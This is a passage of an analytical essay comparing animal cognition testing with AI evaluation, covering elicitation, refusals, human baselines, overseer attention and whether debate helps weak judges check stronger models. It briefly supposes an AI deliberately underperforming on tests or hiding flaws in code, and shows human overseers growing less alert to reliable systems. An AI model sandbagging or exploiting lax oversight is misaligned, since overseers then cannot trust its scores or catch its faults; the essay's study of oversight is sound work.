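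In another of their examples, only the test changed. Pigeons learned to peck several stimuli in a fixed order, and experimenters then showed them two at a time. Monkeys put almost any pair in the right order, but pigeons did so only if the pair included the first or last item. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden switch to pairs had confused the birds, so they trained four pigeons on a list of four items and slipped the middle pair into ordinary sessions, four times among 36 normal trials. All four birds did very well. Monkeys also respond more slowly to items further down a list, as if they were running through it in memory, but pigeons in the original test did not. The birds therefore knew the order, but they may not have remembered it the way monkeys do.

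Other researchers have come to similar conclusions. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers on Macphail's hypothesis. Nearly all the contributors agreed that there are no qualitative differences, and most accepted quantitative ones. However, a collection on this theme isn't a random sample of the field, and two of the contributors, Bastos and Taylor, argue that researchers have not tested the qualitative claim well enough to decide either way.

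### Motivation, attention, reward and personality

Rewards can hide knowledge as well as bring it out. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, seven mice seemed to learn a task at very different speeds when researchers tested them with rewards. Separate probe tests showed that they had learned it at nearly the same fast rate. The scores from the rewarded tests reflected both what the mice knew and how well they used it.

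Schubiger and colleagues reviewed such effects in primates and found that the same condition can help one species and hinder another. When choosing the larger of two quantities, baboons and long-tailed macaques did better with tokens than with raisins, while capuchin monkeys did better with food. An attractive reward makes an animal try harder, but also tempts it to grab before it has compared the two quantities.

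How often guessing succeeds can also affect performance. In a memory test with two containers, a monkey that chooses at random gets food half the time, but with nine containers it gets food only 11% of the time. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better with nine, probably because they had more reason to pay attention. A change that makes a test harder to pass by luck can therefore also improve performance.

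The results for personality are mixed, and many are null:

| Trait or condition | Effect on scores | No effect found |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Anxious long-tailed macaques did worse at reversal learning | – |
| Boldness | Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on some physical tasks | Their social tasks; all tasks in baboons and long-tailed macaques |
| Shyness | Shyer ruffed lemurs did better on social tasks | Ring-tailed lemurs |
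| Social rank | – | Baboons, long-tailed macaques and two lemur species |
| Needing extra time to finish | – | Marmosets and squirrel monkeys |

The last row matters because researchers with limited time often test only the animals that cooperate. If the reluctant ones were also less able, the published scores would be too high. Less motivated monkeys scored as well as the others when researchers let them work at their own pace. Male marmosets became upset more easily than females and took part in fewer trials, but they performed equally well once researchers stopped sessions with agitated animals and left out trials in which the animals weren't paying attention.

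Schubiger and colleagues conclude that motivation and temperament affect scores mainly through attention, and cause little error if researchers control for attention. They consider task design a bigger problem. Colombo and colleagues go further, using the same review to suggest that even quantitative differences may disappear once researchers account for all the variables it lists. The null results count against this suggestion, since a variable that doesn't affect scores can't explain a gap between species. But these results aren't conclusive, because many primate studies are so small that they could miss a moderate effect.

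### Systematic variation

The most direct remedy is to test under many conditions. Nobody can make a goldfish and a rat equally hungry, because there is no common scale of hunger. But an experimenter can vary how long each species goes without food before the test. If the rats succeed and the goldfish fail regardless of how long they have gone without food, hunger is a poor explanation for the difference. The experimenter can then vary the type of reward, the size of the apparatus and so on, until a difference in ability is the only plausible explanation left.

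Macphail recommended this method but observed that researchers rarely use it because it takes so long. Five conditions with four levels each produce $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Changing one condition at a time takes far fewer tests but would have missed the pigeons' ability to match.

Bastos and Taylor suggest an easier safeguard, which is to first give the animal a simpler task with the same materials that it should pass if the conditions suit it. New Caledonian crows at first did badly on the A-not-B task, but after they had practised following the experimenter's hands, they did about as well as great apes. Without this practice, nobody could have known whether the birds lacked self-control or had lost track of the food.

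*Failure to detect a difference* in an ordinary significance test may mean that there is no difference or that the sample was too small to reveal one, and the test can't distinguish the two. Bastos and Taylor recommend Bayesian methods, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The result can favour the null hypothesis, favour a difference, or show that the data are too weak to decide.

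### The Transfer Index

Another remedy first brings all the subjects to the same level and then compares what happens next. The primate researcher Duane Rumbaugh designed the Transfer Index for this purpose. An animal learns which of two objects hides food until it reaches a fixed level of accuracy, however long that takes. The experimenter then moves the food to the other object and compares the animal's accuracy before and after the reversal:

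$$\text{Transfer Index} = \frac{\text{percentage correct after the reversal}}{\text{percentage correct before it}}$$

Suppose one monkey reaches 80% after 50 trials and another after 400. If both score 60% in the trials after the reversal, each has an index of 0.75. The second monkey may have been slower at first because it was nervous or didn't care for the food, but that doesn't lower its index. If it instead scores 40% after the reversal, its index is 0.5. Poor eyesight or indifference to the food is then a weak explanation for the lower index, because the monkey had already reached 80% with the same objects and reward.

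The index removes only influences that affect both stages equally. In *Color preferences affect learning in zebrafish, Danio rerio*, fish from one population preferred red doors. Among those rewarded first for choosing green, 62% chose correctly, rising to 87% after the reward moved to red. Among those rewarded first for choosing red, 87% chose correctly, falling to 38% after the reward moved to green. A ratio like the Transfer Index would be 1.40 for the first group and 0.44 for the second, though both came from the same population. Experimenters can reduce this problem by swapping the colours' roles between animals and averaging the results.

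A subject's history also affects its score. Chimpanzees that spent their first two years in impoverished conditions had lower indices as adults than chimpanzees raised by their mothers, even though all of them had lived at the same facility for the previous six years. The index may well have measured a real difference in flexibility, but that difference came from upbringing, not species.

### Elicitation, reasoning effort and refusal

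AI systems can score well below what they are able to do if elicitation is poor. *Elicitation* means the prompts, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to get a system to show its ability. Test scores alone can't distinguish poor elicitation from poor ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing, and some runs came back empty. Counting those runs as wrong answers would have measured the effect of the limit rather than the models' ability.

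*Reasoning effort* is the amount of computation a model uses on a problem before it answers, and users can set it on many models. Low effort resembles low motivation. A model on a low setting may give the first answer it reaches, much as a monkey may guess because guessing is rewarded half the time. A *refusal* resembles an animal walking away from the apparatus. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions about computer security and answers 72 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 72% if refusals count as errors and 90% if the tester leaves them out. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how many of the 20 it got right.

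Leaving out the marmosets' inattentive trials was fairly safe because the animals' ability didn't seem to depend on their mood. Leaving out a model's refusals is riskier because developers train models to refuse particular kinds of request, so the missing questions may be the ones that matter most, such as how to exploit a security flaw. How to treat refusals also depends on what the tester wants to know. An AI overseer that refuses to examine malicious code can't do that job, so its refusals should count as failures. A developer who wants to know what an overseen system could do if misused should try to measure its ability without refusals, because someone else may find a way around them.

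The comparison with motivation fails in several other ways:

- **Effort adds computation.** A hungry rat has the same brain as a full one. A model that reasons ten times longer does about ten times as much computing, and may solve problems that no prompt could get it to solve quickly. It has no natural "full effort", only a level that someone is willing to pay for. A tester should therefore report scores at several levels of effort.
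- **Testers can repeat the test exactly.** Marmosets did worse on a very easy memory test at the end of a series than at the beginning, perhaps because they had lost interest. A fresh copy of a model has no memory of earlier trials and doesn't get tired. Systematic variation is therefore much cheaper for AI, although there is still no finite list of prompts to try.
- **Training can create the ability.** A little extra training may teach a model to present its answers properly, but a lot of training may teach it the subject. The pigeons raise the same doubt, since their improved training may have uncovered a matching rule or helped to build one. Testing with very different material helps, because an ability that appears only on questions like those in the extra training probably came from it.

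An AI system might also underperform deliberately, in which case neither greater effort nor a better prompt need reveal what it can do.

Macphail's null hypothesis is a poor starting point for AI systems. Vertebrates share a long evolutionary history, whereas a developer may know that one model had a thousand times as much training compute as another. Safety is another reason. Wrongly concluding that a pigeon can't match colours endangers nobody, but if testers wrongly conclude that an AI system can't hide a flaw in code it writes, its overseer may not look for one. It is therefore safer to treat a system's failure as inconclusive until testers have tried hard to get it to succeed.

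### How hard the overseer looks

The overseer's score also depends on effort and attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready. In two of the six tasks, the code had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

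Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than the required check, but the extra work often could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

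| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Looked into a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced the revealing evidence, and in the other nine the participant had the evidence but didn't make a correct repair. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures, so an overseer's confidence would have been a poor warning of failure.

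Some of this was due to a lack of skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. But 16 people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they tended to say they had been more thorough on the one they caught. One participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain part of the increase. Even so, the same people did better with the same tools, which would shrink any capability gap researchers calculated from their scores.

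The effect of time is harder to interpret. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Longer inspection may have led them to the defect, but repairing it also takes time. An experimenter would have to set the time limits to separate these two explanations.

The overseer's attention may also depend on the system it oversees. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but the pattern fits older findings that people monitor reliable machines less closely. If it holds, a system that seldom fails visibly makes its overseer less alert, and the gap widens even though neither side's abilities have changed.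 AI judges can also accept work without verifying it, though not out of boredom.

### Which conditions to compare

Suppose a company asks an overseer and an AI system to decide whether the same pieces of code contain a fault. Under normal conditions, the overseer is right 62% of the time. With more time, better tools and a reminder of what to look for, it reaches 78%. The system scores 85% on its default setting and 93% with high reasoning effort and a carefully written prompt.

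| Overseer | System | Gap in percentage points | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, 78% | Normal, 85% | 7 | 81 |
| Best, 78% | Best, 93% | 15 | 229 |
| Normal, 62% | Normal, 85% | 23 | 216 |
| Normal, 62% | Best, 93% | 31 | 364 |

The gap ranges from 7 to 31 points depending on the testing conditions, even though the tasks, the overseer and the system stay the same. When both sides go from normal to best conditions, the gap shrinks in percentage points but grows slightly in Elo points. If a report gives the gap without the conditions, readers can't tell which of these rows it refers to.

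A company that wants to know what will happen in an ordinary week needs to compare the two sides under normal conditions. To measure how far apart their abilities are, a researcher needs to test both at their best, and by Macphail's argument the same is true of comparisons between animals. The 7-point gap comes from pairing a well-supported overseer with a system whose abilities nobody has tried hard to elicit. It is the figure most favorable to the overseer, and a laboratory can easily produce it by accident if it recruits experts, gives them plenty of time, and then runs the system on its default setting. Comparisons between apes and children have had similar problems with unequal treatment.

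The 31-point gap is the prudent figure for safety planning, because real reviewers are often busy and someone may later run the system with better prompts or more computing power. Even this figure may be too low, since 93% is only the best score the testers managed to elicit. The table also shows that better conditions for reviewers would cut the gap from 31 points to 15, which the company can weigh against the cost of the extra hours.

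## Fair comparison of humans with apes and with AI systems

Human subjects have easily overlooked advantages in experiments. Other humans designed the test, and most people can follow spoken instructions and know what a pointing finger means. Comparative psychologists have argued for almost twenty years about how much of the gap between children and apes comes from such advantages. The same doubts apply to the human scores AI developers compare their systems with.

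### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outperformed the apes by a similar amount on every kind of task. The researchers favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, that humans evolved special skills for learning from one another. It predicts that children this young will outperform apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

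The ten physical tasks included following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two amounts, and getting food with a stick. The six social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, using a person's gaze or pointing gesture to find food, and getting the attention of someone who was looking away.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
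| Telling from a rattle which cup holds food | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Getting food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a person's cues to find food | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Pointing at the cup with the food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis. But the tie on physical tasks depends on the stick task, which each subject tried only once. Each overall score averages three groups of tasks, and the stick task makes up a quarter of one group. Without it, the children lead the chimpanzees by about five points. Leaving out the copying task shrinks the social gap from 38 points to 20. Subjects passed that task only if they used the demonstrator's method, and Herrmann and colleagues later explained that apes often prefer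 to solve such problems in their own way. The chimpanzees' score of 10% on the copying task therefore reflects preference as well as ability.

In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same battery to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes, and the two lineages separated more than 20 million years ago. Even so, the monkeys did about as well as the apes on quantities, copying and communication. Chimpanzees did better on tasks about causes, mainly because no monkey used the stick. On the two tasks labelled "theory of mind", macaques averaged 59% and chimpanzees 40%.

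The macaques' advantage over chimpanzees came mostly from looking up when a person looked up, which may be little more than a reflex, so Schmitt and colleagues don't conclude that macaques understand other minds better. Monkeys and apes may really be similar in these skills, or the battery may be bad at separating them. Copying, for example, had a floor effect, with both apes and monkeys scoring close to zero. The researchers also warn that many of the tasks come from research on how children develop specifically human skills. Such a battery could easily detect a gap between a child and a chimpanzee but miss one between a chimpanzee and a macaque.

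### What differed besides the species

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that reported a human advantage over apes, including the 2007 battery. They found that the groups differed in much more than species:

- **Testing environment:** The apes were in cages, and the children were not.
- **Preparation:** The children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over, while most of the apes had grown up in institutions. In one study, two apes raised by humans followed pointing about as well as the children, but the researchers had averaged their scores with those of the other apes.
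- **Sampling:** Most of the children came from families who had answered advertisements. The apes were whichever ones a zoo, sanctuary or laboratory had available.
- **Procedure:** The researchers often gave the two groups different versions of a task.
- **Age:** The children in the 2007 study were two, and the apes were between three and 21. Only one of the nine studies had any overlap in age.

One of the nine studies tested whether infants and apes would point at something out of reach from a distance or walk up to it first. About half of the infants pointed from a distance, but none of the ten apes did. The researchers took this as evidence of a uniquely human ability to recognise what two individuals both know. But the infants' toys were less than two metres away, and the apes' food was six metres away. When Leavens and colleagues offered food to 166 chimpanzees at about the infants'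 distance, roughly half of them signalled from where they were. Matching the distance removed the difference, although the two experiments still differed in other ways.

This is a warning about all such comparisons, but it doesn't show that every reported gap has a similar cause. The objection about cages is also weaker for the 2007 battery, because the children sat behind a plexiglass window, as some of the apes did, while other apes sat behind mesh. Haun (2016) points out that the children copied more than the chimpanzees even when both were behind barriers.

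### The defenders' reply

De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that a member of another species had tested the apes. The children also received verbal instructions and had a parent beside them who might have given unintended cues. Herrmann and colleagues answered that most of these disadvantages should have hurt the apes on physical tasks too, where chimpanzees had matched the children. This is a good argument, because it uses the apes' own physical scores as a control. It fails only if a disadvantage affects social tasks in particular, as de Waal and colleagues thought a human tester did.

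Herrmann and colleagues had some evidence against this. The only study they knew of that compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference in how well apes learned from them. The children were also shyer than the apes with unfamiliar people and objects, and shyness did not correlate with social scores in any species. Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, add that there is no evidence that captive apes are less skilled than wild ones, and some evidence that human-raised apes are more skilled.

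But the last point helps the critics as much as the defenders. If living with people improves an ape's scores, sanctuary apes can't show what their species can learn. *The Role of Socio-Communicative Rearing Environments* (Russell, Lyn and Schaeffer, 2011) compared apes raised in close communication with humans with apes from ordinary zoo and laboratory settings. The first group did better, especially on communication, and scored much like the children in the 2007 study. Upbringing is therefore a disadvantage that the defenders' argument can't rule out. Being orphaned seems to matter less. *Psychological Health of Orphan Bonobos and Chimpanzees in African Sanctuaries* reports no difference on social tasks between 14 orphans and 14 apes raised by their mothers, though the orphans did worse on physical tasks.

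### Which differences remain

Later experiments removed some of the other differences between the groups. Wobber (2014) compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, from two to four. The children were already ahead on social tasks at two, so the apes' ages don't explain that lead. The groups did equally well on physical tasks at two, but the children were ahead by four, so the 2007 tie depended on the children's age.

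*Prelinguistic human infants and great apes show different communicative strategies* (Gretscher, Tempelmann and colleagues, 2017) compared 20-month-old infants with apes in the same layout. Both groups took account of where the reward was and whether the experimenter was facing them. But when a screen separated the reward from the experimenter, only the infants tended to point to the reward from where the experimenter could see them. Apes that stayed in view pointed towards the experimenter, and those that pointed to the reward tended to do so out of the experimenter's sight. The comparison was still not fully matched, because the infants were asking for toy blocks and the apes for food.

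The difference between apes and humans in following a pointing finger has become smaller. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* objects that in earlier reports of success by apes, the finger was nearly always within ten centimetres of the target, so an ape might have thought the person was reaching for it. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter avoided this problem by standing midway between two boxes 1.5 metres apart. Nine chimpanzees chose the correct box in 53% of trials when the experimenter only pointed and looked, and in 73% when the experimenter also called the animal's name and made the grunts that chimpanzees make over food. With grunts and gaze but no pointing, they scored 46%, so they weren't finding the box from the sounds alone. Infants in similar tests score 64% at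 14 months and 77% at 18 months.

The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn in 2007. Young children do better than apes of the same age at learning from humans and communicating with them, and their lead is larger than on physical tasks. However, nobody has determined how much of that lead evolved and how much comes from growing up among people. The experiments on pointing distance and attention also show that some reported gaps were much too large.

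### The chimpanzee Ayumu and the students

In another well-known case, the ape had the advantage. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported in 2007 that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten university students at a memory task. Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen, then white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and the students were both right about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen, Ayumu still scored about 80%, while the students scored about 40%.

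Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and they matched Ayumu's accuracy. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two trained students did even better than Ayumu. Two people are enough to refute the claim that humans can't match Ayumu, but not to show what a typical person would achieve. The choice of chimpanzee mattered too. Like the students in the original study, Ayumu's mother, Ai, became less accurate as the display time got shorter, so the headline result came from comparing an exceptional chimpanzee with average people.

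The children in the 2007 battery had a lifetime of practice with human gestures, and Ayumu had long practice with the numerals. Both groups of researchers attributed the differences in performance to species, but they may have been partly due to experience.

### Human baselines for AI

A *human baseline* is the score that people achieve on a test given to an AI system. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons of people and machines should distinguish competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a particular test). For example, an image classifier that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may call a patch of coloured noise an armadillo, which no person would say unprompted. But when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the machine's labels, people often picked the same label as the machine, so some of the apparent difference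 in perception came from the difference in possible answers.

Firestone suggests giving machines people's limits, giving people machines' limits, or adapting the task to each. Applying the same rules to both doesn't always make the comparison fair. A closed-book test keeps a doctor from looking up a rare disease, but it doesn't remove what a language model has already learned from a vast amount of medical text.

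Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and found that many were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support a meaningful comparison. They published a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, and its most basic item is who the people are. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in the relevant field scored 65%, while highly educated people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. A model that scores 50% is therefore 15 points behind the specialists and 16 points ahead of the people from other fields.

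Changing the time limit can also reverse a gap. METR reported in 2024 that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on machine-learning research tasks when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. Current agents are far more capable, but a baseline with a single time limit would still hide this kind of effect.

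Pay and practice matter in human tests for the same reasons that hunger and training matter in animal tests. A volunteer with nothing at stake may stop at the first plausible answer, so testers can offer a bonus for correct answers. They can also let people practise until their scores stop rising, especially if the AI's developer has trained it on thousands of similar problems. Reporting scores from both before and after practice is useful because a company may want to know how well a new reviewer would do in the first week.

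### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In 2025 Microsoft reported that its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 20% for 21 experienced generalist physicians. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the doctors had worked without the textbooks or colleagues they would normally consult, and that 21 doctors were too few for broad conclusions.

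Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents the version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026, which added doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. The doctors and the AI worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

| Cases | Physicians | AI | Gap in percentage points | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 61 | 495 |
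| Very hard, physicians with references | 36% | 83% | 47 | 375 |
| Emergency department | 47% | 80% | 33 | 262 |

If the two groups of doctors were otherwise alike, reference materials narrowed the gap by 14 points. Each doctor still worked alone, while MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that debate the diagnosis as a panel. The doctors were also generalists, and hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test. The gap was considerably smaller on the emergency cases, which are more typical of ordinary medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation can't establish whether patients would do better.

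These doubts are mostly about the human baseline, but the AI's score is out of date. Its best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A fairer human baseline would shrink the gap, but a current model might widen it again.

### A specialist as overseer

If a hospital asks a specialist to approve or reject the AI's diagnoses, the 47-point gap is the wrong measure, because it compares the AI with a generalist. On GPQA, specialists scored 31 points higher than experts from other fields. If specialists had the same advantage on Microsoft's hard cases, they would score 67%, still 16 points below the AI. This is only an illustration, since answering multiple-choice science questions is very different from diagnosing a patient.

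The hospital also has to find the right specialist before anyone knows the diagnosis. A kidney specialist might be excellent at kidney disease but no better than a generalist when the kidneys are failing because of a rare infection. TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* describes this as a trade-off between a generalist's range and a specialist's depth, which Microsoft says AI doesn't face. A fair test would send each case to the specialist who would receive it in practice, including cases that go to the wrong department.

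A specialist who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve its results, but only if they wrongly overrule few of its correct diagnoses. At 83% accuracy, the AI gets about 252 of the 304 cases right and 52 wrong. If the specialist wrongly overrules a tenth of the correct diagnoses, that adds 25 mistakes. The specialist then has to correct 25 of the AI's 52 errors, nearly half, to break even. The scores of doctors and AI working separately don't show whether a specialist could do this. To find out, researchers would have to show specialists the AI's diagnoses and the evidence for them, then count the corrections and the new mistakes.

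## Solving problems and checking answers as separate gaps

A specialist who reviews an AI system's diagnosis doesn't have to find the disease, only to judge whether the proposed one fits the evidence. Most capability scores measure how well a system solves problems by itself, but debate and consultancy depend on at least four abilities:

| Ability | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Solving a task | Share of problems solved without help |
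| Checking a given answer | Shares of right answers accepted and of wrong answers rejected |
| Explaining or persuading | How often a judge comes to accept the argued answer |
| Resisting persuasion | How often a judge keeps a right answer when someone argues for a wrong one |

Each ability has its own capability gap, and an overseer can be far behind the system on one and level with it on another.

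### When checking is easier than solving

In a Sudoku puzzle, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9. A hard puzzle can take a person an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a few minutes, because the person only has to confirm that the original digits are still there and look for repeats in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Suppose a novice solves 10 of 100 hard puzzles and an AI system solves all of them. The gap between them is 90 percentage points on solving and close to zero on checking.

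Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. Developers can also use this difference in training. *RLVE* (2025) describes a program that makes Sudoku puzzles by hiding cells in a finished grid and checks a model's answers against the rules, so the program never has to solve one itself.

Other tasks are about as hard to check as to solve. If a system reports that a village had 412 inhabitants in 1890, an overseer without reference books can check the figure only by already knowing it. With the census, finding the figure takes no longer than checking it. The obvious way to check the total of a long column of numbers is to add them up again. On tasks like these, an overseer who is behind the system at solving will usually be about as far behind at checking.

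Checking an answer can even be harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. An overseer could reject any program that isn't obviously safe, but this would also discard good ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work by West and colleagues in which AI models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

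In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike points out that judging whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it. An AI critic that reports bugs can therefore help a weaker reviewer. But if the critic reports nothing, the reviewer still has the harder task of deciding whether the code is sound or the critic missed something.

### How to score a checker

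AI models generally score higher at checking answers than at solving problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then grade each step of their own work. On nearly all the problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly.

This is a low bar, however, because a checker that approves every step would have an accuracy equal to the share of correct steps. A higher score shows some ability to detect errors, but the difference between the two percentages does not measure how much easier checking is than solving.

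Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure that gives such a checker no credit. Imagine that a model keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. *Verifier gain* is how much more often the accepted answer is right than an ordinary answer:

$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

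Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right and 12 wrong answers out of every 100, so 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. A checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine tasks. Better solvers tended to be more accurate checkers, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models of the same family. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different family than the solver, and it helped more on mathematics and logic tasks than on others. An overseer's solving score therefore predicts its checking ability poorly unless we also know whose answers it will check.

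### Persuading and resisting persuasion

A model that persuades well may also be easy to persuade. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) ranked small versions of Mistral and Phi-3 among both the most persuasive and the most easily persuaded models it tested. DeepSeek-R1 resisted persuasion best but was only an average persuader. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), a Falcon model with seven billion parameters was the best persuader, while GPT-4o was by far the hardest to talk out of a correct answer. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted much better when they reasoned before answering, so resistance also depends on the settings. These models are old, but the results show why a single score can't measure both persuasiveness and resistance to persuasion.

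A useful test includes arguments for both right and wrong answers, because a judge that never changes its mind would resist every bad argument but learn nothing from a good one. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. In consultancy, when people started with the wrong answer and the AI argued for the right one, they switched to the right answer 75% of the time. When they started with the right answer and the AI argued against it, they gave it up 51% of the time. Arguments for the right answer therefore changed people's minds only 24 percentage points more often than arguments for the wrong one.

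### Five pairs of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a gap in solving predicts when debate will help. The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a strong model proposes a solution, and another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. No model has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, and the judge sees the whole problem.

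The judge's score is *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 values, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. Each F1 value combines the share of answers of that kind that the judge identifies with how often it is correct when it gives that verdict. The checker with a gain of 22 points would score 81 out of 100, and one that approved everything would score 38.

| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate | Judge verified, consultancy | Judge verified, debate |
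|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The "alone" columns give the share of problems each model solved by itself, and the gains show the improvement over consultancy in macro-F1 points. The last two gains could be due to chance, but the experiment could have missed a real gain of three to five points.

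The solving gap doesn't separate the successful pairs from the others. The first Qwen pair has a gap of 8.5 points and gained 14 from debate. The gpt-oss pair has a gap of 8.7 and gained almost nothing, and the second Qwen pair has a gap of 13.2 and gained nothing. Converting the solve rates to Elo doesn't help, since the three gaps become 70, 65 and 95 points.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in all three successful pairs and in neither of the others. The first is that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones when the judge saw only the problem and the answer. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the second Qwen pair, it was only 0.7 points better. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at solving problems, so that difference alone did not make a critic useful to its judge.

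The second condition is that the judge verified the critic's claims. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge itself worked through the problem, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the right verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. It tended to summarise what the critic had said without checking it.

In the successful pairs, debate helped mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. False approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges ended within three points of the critic's score. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. A shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one verdict would have worked just as well.

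The gain from debate depends heavily on the baseline. Under the original instructions, the first Qwen judge had to be sceptical and construct its own test of the answer. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose from 69 to 77 while its debate score hardly changed, so the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters reduced the gain from 14 points to 3, again because the judge's score without a critic rose. A small gain from debate can therefore mean that the judge needs little help.

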